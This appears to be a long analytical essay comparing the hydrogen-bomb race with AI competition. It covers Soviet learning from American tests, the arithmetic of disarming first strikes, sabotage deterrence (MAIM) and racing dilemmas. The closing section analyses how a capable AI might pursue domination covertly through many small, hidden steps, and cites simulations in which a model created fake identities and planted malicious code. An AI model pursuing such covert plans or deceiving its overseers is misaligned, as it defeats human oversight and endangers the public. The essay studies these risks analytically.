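An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and a hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light ones. In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam of Los Alamos found a workable two-stage design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952 in the Pacific. The device, called Mike, released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons).

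Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, had urged the government to postpone the Mike test. He had led the review of the debris from the first Soviet bomb and knew how much it revealed about the bomb's type and construction. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, also thought Soviet scientists "would get a lot of information" from Mike. Bush wanted to offer the Soviet Union an agreement that neither side would test hydrogen bombs. He called it "self-policing", because each side would immediately know if the other broke it. If he was right, the United States could have protected its secret and slowed the Soviet Union by giving up one experiment, but that experiment was the only sure way to find out whether the design worked.

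Hirsch and Mathews concluded that Mike's debris may well have given the Soviet Union the idea of compressing the fuel. They relied largely on interviews with Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Compressed fuel produces an extremely dense burst of neutrons, and uranium atoms in Mike absorbed so many that they turned into elements nobody had seen before. Bethe thought a competent team could infer compression from this, and that three years was about the time needed to turn the clue into a bomb. He also said British scientists had told him they learned the idea from Soviet debris. But he could not prove that Soviet scientists had learned it from Mike's debris, and Hirsch and Mathews accept that nobody had shown this.

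De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, doubted that evidence of compression was enough to reveal the bomb's design. American scientists published the discovery of the new elements in 1955. From openly published data, De Geer calculated that the fuel had reached at least 13 times its normal density, and about 100 times if only 10 to 20% of it burned. Anyone could have done this calculation by 1962, yet the design did not become public until 1979. The difficult part was working out how to compress the fuel.

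De Geer proposed a better clue, plutonium left over from the atomic bomb that set off the fusion. If that bomb had been right next to the fusion fuel, neutrons would have destroyed nearly all its plutonium. In debris from a Chinese test in 1976, De Geer found that about 16% of the plutonium came from that bomb, so it must have been apart from the fusion fuel. However, the method requires measuring neptunium-239 within the first few weeks, because half of it decays every 2.4 days.

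### What Soviet scientists learned

Soviet scientists collected dust from Mike far too late to use De Geer's clue. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a secret report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), says that they first caught some in March 1953, at least three and a half months after the test. By then, less than a trillionth of the neptunium was left. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main Soviet designers, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow, hoping to find traces of Mike, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

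The Soviet Union first collected radioactive debris systematically in 1954, when the United States tested more hydrogen bombs. Soviet aircraft flew 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China but found about a hundredth of the expected radioactivity. Kurchatov and colleagues could tell that the American bombs used fusion, but wrongly concluded that these two-stage bombs resembled the single-stage Soviet bomb of 1953. By the time they finished their report in February 1955, Soviet designers had known the two-stage principle for almost a year.

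News of the tests had more effect than the debris. German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1952, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that the Soviets first responded to Mike by ordering that every effort go into their existing single-stage design. Soviet scientists had just proved that another of their designs could not work, and were losing hope of making the single-stage bomb much more powerful, when they heard reports of the next big American test, Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954. The reports convinced them that an effective method existed, so they concentrated on the one possibility left, a two-stage bomb. They found the key idea in March and April 1954 and tested it successfully on 22 November 1955, less than 21 months after Bravo.

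Soviet veterans had reason to play down foreign help. Holloway describes a bitter dispute in Russia about whether scientists or spies deserved the credit, and Reed and Kramish point out that most scientists couldn't know what their superiors had received from spies. The 1955 report is stronger evidence because its writers were telling their own government what they could and couldn't detect.

Spies had also delivered part of the answer years before. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Fuchs handed over a document in March 1948 that described using radiation to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. Soviet scientists did not see how important this was, and neither did Teller or Ulam until 1951. Soviet secrecy made matters worse. Officials refused to show Sakharov's group stolen data on fusion, then sent them the figures without naming the source in April 1949,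 twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones.

Every later country knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but some still took much longer than others to build one. The table uses De Geer's dates for the first hydrogen bombs.

| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6.2 |
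| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 4.6 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8.5 |

France took longer than the United States, even though it started 15 years later. Hints and public successes help a follower only if it has people who can use them and a government that makes the work a priority.

### Castle Bravo

Bravo's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. About 40% of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. They discovered in the full-scale test that it also produced large amounts of tritium, through a reaction their calculations had left out.

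Fallout reached more than 230 people on atolls in the Marshall Islands, and the United States took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, the worst affected. Many residents had burns and lost hair, and most of the young children there later developed thyroid disease. Ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September.

The boat brought samples of the fallout back to Japan, where chemists found uranium-237. This forms when a very fast neutron, like those produced by fusion, knocks another neutron out of ordinary uranium. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project in 1944, used the Japanese measurements to infer that the bomb worked in three steps. An atomic explosion started fusion, neutrons from the fusion then split ordinary uranium around the fuel, and this splitting supplied much of the energy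 and most of the fallout. He published this in 1955. The accident had let outsiders work out these steps, but not how the bomb's first stage compressed the second.

Islanders and fishermen suffered most of the losses, which did little to slow the programme. The United States exploded another hydrogen bomb less than four weeks later. The Soviet Union set off its own two-stage bomb at half strength to limit the danger, as *Sakharov's turning point* (2014) describes, but the blast still killed a soldier and a small girl. Over the following years, public anger about fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Because the treaty applied to both countries, it did not end the United States' lead.

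### What carries over to AI

The bombing of Hiroshima and the Bravo test each led the Soviet Union to concentrate on a goal it had been pursuing half-heartedly or in the wrong way. News of a competitor's success can have the same effect on an AI developer.

The comparison with nuclear testing is much weaker for detection. An AI experiment leaves no fallout, so the leader has no equivalent of the weather plane that found the Soviet test within a week. For the same reason, an AI experiment that broke an agreement would not reveal the violation, as a nuclear test would have under Bush's proposed agreement.

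Copying should also be faster in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to mine uranium, build a reactor and learn to handle plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model needs only chips to run on. The 49-month gap is therefore a poor guide to AI, where followers have matched released models within months. Chip factories are the closest parallel to the Soviet reactors, since a country that can't buy advanced chips may need years to learn to make them.

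The remaining difference between AI and nuclear weapons favours the leader in AI, because an AI model can help to design its successor, so an AI lead could widen. Owning an atomic bomb did not make physicists better at designing the next one, so the American lead did not reinforce itself. The gap fell from 49 months for the atomic bomb to 36 for the hydrogen bomb. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997) shows that the Soviet Union was ahead in one respect by 1955, because it had dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, which the United States first did in May 1956.

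## Using an advantage that cannot be rehearsed

Premise 6 is that the leader can turn what it has learned into power before others respond. A state seeking domination could outgrow or buy off many of its opponents, but it would eventually face governments that refuse to give in, some of them with nuclear weapons. It would have only one chance to disarm a nuclear-armed government, because it cannot practise on the real target and the target strikes back if the attack fails.

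A lead in ordinary experiments gives limited confidence that an attack like this would work. An experiment shows how something behaves under the conditions of the test, and an opponent can change those conditions. A protein will bind the same way next week, but a submarine commander who suspects the boat is being tracked will change course. The attack also has to work against every target at once, whereas most experiments show only that a method usually works.

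Untested designs sometimes work the first time, as the uranium bomb did at Hiroshima. But its designers only had to predict physics, and even those predictions can be wrong. Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the force its designers expected.

### What a disarming strike has to achieve

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They told 80,000 Hours in a podcast interview that deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, which is a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. An attacker could remove that capability by destroying all the country's weapons in a "splendid first strike", disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

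Submarines are especially hard to find because they are quiet, they can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can add false signals, for example by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine may have lost.

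Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to spotting these in satellite images, and the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can study. The defender can hide the trucks under netting, build fake ones or drive faster. None of this takes advanced AI, so a country that is behind in AI can protect itself without catching up.

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, and decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect system would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled in beforehand.

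Winter-Levy considers a cyber-attack on the command networks the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. The attacker can't test its malware on the real network, because the test could look like the beginning of a first strike. It has to test on a copy, which will be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### The arithmetic of 300 warheads

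Rodriguez's *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a summary of the interview, argues that even a 95% effective first strike would not be enough, because the surviving 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

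average number of survivors = 300 × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*³⁰⁰

The last column of the table shows how many successful tests in a row would give the attacker 95% confidence that *p* is at least that high.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 2 in 10 million | 59 |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | About 300 |
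| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% | About 8,500 |

An attacker that wants a 90% chance of facing no surviving warheads must miss no more than about one warhead in 2,850. Although a developer can test a computer program 8,500 times, no navy can stage that many attacks on hidden submarines whose crews are trying to get away. Tests against its own submarines would show only how well the method works on those submarines.

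Some strategists don't require perfection. Supporters of "damage limitation", long American government policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. On this view, reducing 300 warheads to 15 is a real gain, and it could make American threats to escalate more believable. Winter-Levy says most academics disagree, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating. How much damage a government would accept remains a political question, however good AI becomes.

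### When the warheads share a weakness

Real warheads are not destroyed independently of each other. Suppose the same 300 are on ten submarines, 30 to a boat, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each boat. On average 15 warheads still survive, but the chance that none survives is now 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The defender can lower that chance by spreading its weapons over more hiding places.

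Command networks could be an even greater shared weakness. Suppose a cyber-attack has an 80% chance of blocking every launch order, and if it fails, the attacker still destroys each warhead with 95% probability. An average of three warheads then remain usable, the same as in the 99% row of the table. But the chance of no retaliation is 80% instead of 5%, because one successful cyber-attack blocks every launch.

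Nuclear states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. If a backup like these worked half the time, the attacker's 80% would fall to 40%.

Shared weaknesses can also hurt the attacker. If one kind of decoy fools the AI that identifies missile trucks, the AI may miss dozens of trucks at once. The 80% is an estimate from a copy of the network. An error in that copy could make thousands of rehearsals wrong in the same way, and it would affect the whole attack.

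### Whether cheaper weapons could change the result

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses a spending contest. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage shifts to the defence.

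Cheap interceptors would change the example a lot. If a strike destroys 95% of the 300 warheads and interceptors stop 90% of the rest, the chance that nothing gets through is about 22%. If the interceptors stop 99%, the chance is 86%. These figures again assume independence, and that the defender retaliates only with missiles.

A tenfold fall in costs is possible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between about half and 70% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale points out that production includes much office work, that the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing, and that military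 products carry extra paperwork, so AI could lower production costs too.

The attacker would also have to build a great deal. Pimpale describes radar satellites that look for submarine wakes, laser satellites that can detect even stationary submarines, underwater drones that follow the boats, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Rivals could watch the construction. A leader six months ahead in AI would have to keep its lead until the work was finished, or rivals would soon have AI that cut their costs too. Rivals could also build more missiles, though Pimpale expects that one with much weaker AI would lose the spending contest.

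Better analysis of data that a state already collects would be more dangerous, because rivals might not notice it. According to Winter-Levy, a "window of vulnerability" opens if AI produces an advantage faster than other states adapt. The nearest precedent is from the Cold War. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the period between the 1960s and the 1980s, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all together with the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

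Someone would still have to decide to use a temporary advantage. Lalwani imagines telling the American president that an AI knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to launch hundreds of warheads based on a claim that nobody could check in advance. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even between 1945 and 1949, when it had no atomic bomb to retaliate with.

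### Which routes a leader can rehearse

A disarming strike is the extreme case. Other routes to power allow more practice.

| Route | What the leader can practise | What it can't practise |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Almost everything, in ordinary business | Little, since no single act decides the outcome |
| Cyber operations | Attacks on simulated networks and copies of known software | Attacks on secret networks with alert defenders |
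| Persuasion | Messages to users, voters or test groups | Changing a hostile government's mind in a crisis |
| New weapons | Tests of components, exercises, small wars | A full campaign against a nuclear-armed state |

Economic growth carries the least risk of sudden failure, because a company or country can correct its mistakes as it goes. But wealth alone gives limited power over a nuclear state. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot make it do much against its will. That advantage is ten times the income gap Sytsma used as his threshold in the RAND model. North Korea also borders China, so nuclear weapons may not be the whole explanation. A richer state can still use its money to prepare the other routes.

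Cyber operations are further along. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The quickest run cost an estimated $50, so an attacker could afford thousands more rehearsals and raise that lower bound, but would not learn from them how a secret command network differs from the simulation.

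There is much less evidence about persuasion. A company with a popular chatbot can learn every day which answers change people's minds, and followers with fewer users can't match that practice. Persuading a government to give up its nuclear weapons is a different task, because officials have advisers, rivals and reasons to distrust a foreign AI. States have used information operations, cyber operations and sanctions to coerce nuclear-armed opponents, with a record Winter-Levy calls "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

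With new weapons, the leader can test each part and still not know how the whole campaign would go. Field tests of missiles or drones also let rivals start work on countermeasures. If the leader kept its weapons secret until it needed them, it would be using them for the first time in the war that mattered most.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals who expect a leader to become unbeatable have a reason to act early. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. If every major power knows this, each may hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before the rival can use it, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens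 to retaliate after an attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threat could start small, with cyber-attacks and tampering with models, and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It suggests that a standoff of this kind may arise by default. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the targets are exposed because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

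#### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage the right project only if it knows what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, since a better algorithm can matter as much. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American policymakers. Progress may also come in bursts and at many sites, and the spying needed to follow it could help the spying country compete in the AI race.

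False alarms and missed threats could both be disastrous. Suppose one large data centre in twenty is part of a bid for dominance, and spies correctly flag 90% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct, but a state that ignored them might miss a real bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but it doesn't help a state decide whether to attack. They also want states to agree on inspections and other ways to check each other's data centres, which could help a great deal if rivals accept inspectors before they trust each other.

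#### Knowing where the line is

Deterrence also needs some shared idea of what would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* object that AI development has no clear red lines. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes how a leader could exploit this by "salami-slicing", adding chips and enlarging its training runs so gradually that no single step provokes a response.

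Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a line at fully autonomous AI research, where a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyber-attack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. Their line would still be hard to apply. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had about doubled while people were still making some decisions, so AI may take over the research gradually, with no obvious day when it becomes fully autonomous.

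David Abecassis, a critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, thinks autonomous research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to set their threshold for an attack much earlier, at a point where the danger is less certain and an attack is harder to justify.

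#### Whether the threat would work

Sabotage may deter less than nuclear retaliation because a state whose project is sabotaged ends up little worse off than if it had given up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make this objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Suppose sabotage would stop a project 80% of the time and do no other harm. A state that races has a 20% chance of winning, and a state that stops has none, so it might as well race. To deter it, a successful attack would also have to do it harm at least a quarter as large as the value of winning.

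Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Protecting data centres takes money and time away from research, and a state that refuses every inspection reveals something about its intentions. Rivals can then respond step by step, but each step risks a war. Rehman and his co-authors worry about attacks based on poor intelligence and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think that description fits the bid for dominance better and see sabotage as self-defence, though the state under attack may disagree.

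Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as leader and China as the state that might attack:

1. China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70% likely).
2. If so, China acts in ways that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

These figures multiply to about 25%. They are one analyst's judgement, and the last two depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The second step alone would matter for a head start, because a six-month delay is longer than most of the leads in public comparisons. But the delay would help China only if its own projects continued.

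Others at RAND want to make an attack less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making AI systems and their supply chains resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends resilience along with restraint and mutual assurances. The emphasis on resilience conflicts with MAIM on one point. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn against hardening data centres in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation, because rivals can't deter a project they can't sabotage.

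### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the case for racing on its own terms. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the race itself threatens the survival of the states in it, in three ways:

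- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is complete.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat every other military could also defeat its owner's. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to make the AI safe.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who control such an AI would have the same advantage over their own country.

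If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears. But keeping the work secret gives the rival more reason to use force, so protecting a lead supports premise 4 while putting premise 6 at risk.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. They use payoffs like these for illustration:

| One state's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
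|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were above 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

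People who favour keeping a lead tend to value winning highly and fear losing even more. Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner fears what an authoritarian state would do with superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how such fears can justify a race. Suppose the United States cares only about survival, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It will then build one. An agreement would change that decision only if the United States believed the agreement had cut the 20% to below 10%. That requires a way of checking the other side's data centres that both sides trust.

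Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can also take a position between racing and stopping, by keeping a general technological advantage without rushing to superintelligence. Their argument is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large military advantage short of domination, because rivals would then have less reason to start a war over it, but that person also lacks the strongest reason for hurrying.

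### Avoiding open confrontation

Like the humans in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a sufficiently capable AI, or a state using one, might never make a move that its opponents recognise as an attack. It could take many small steps instead of making a single untested strike, learning from each result and dropping whatever didn't work.

Each step would also carry a risk of discovery. If a plan takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that someone notices is 63%. For a 90% chance of staying hidden, the risk per step has to be about 0.1%. A cleverer planner could take fewer or safer steps, but like the attacker with 300 warheads, it couldn't measure such small risks without many trials.

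Some evidence shows that current models can act covertly. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. A covert plan would need actions like these, though deceiving people in a simulation is much easier than deceiving several intelligence services for months.

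The break-in at Hugging Face is mixed evidence from outside a simulation, because it caught OpenAI unaware but Hugging Face detected it. The agents may have made little effort to hide. Any evidence of this sort is also biased, since nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed.

A covert plan is most plausible when it needs only computers and information, as with stealing secrets, planting flaws in software or analysing satellite images. Military domination also requires weapons, factories and people to run them. An AI could hide the purpose of some of these by working through ordinary companies, but the more it built, the more chances its opponents would have to discover the plan while they could still respond.
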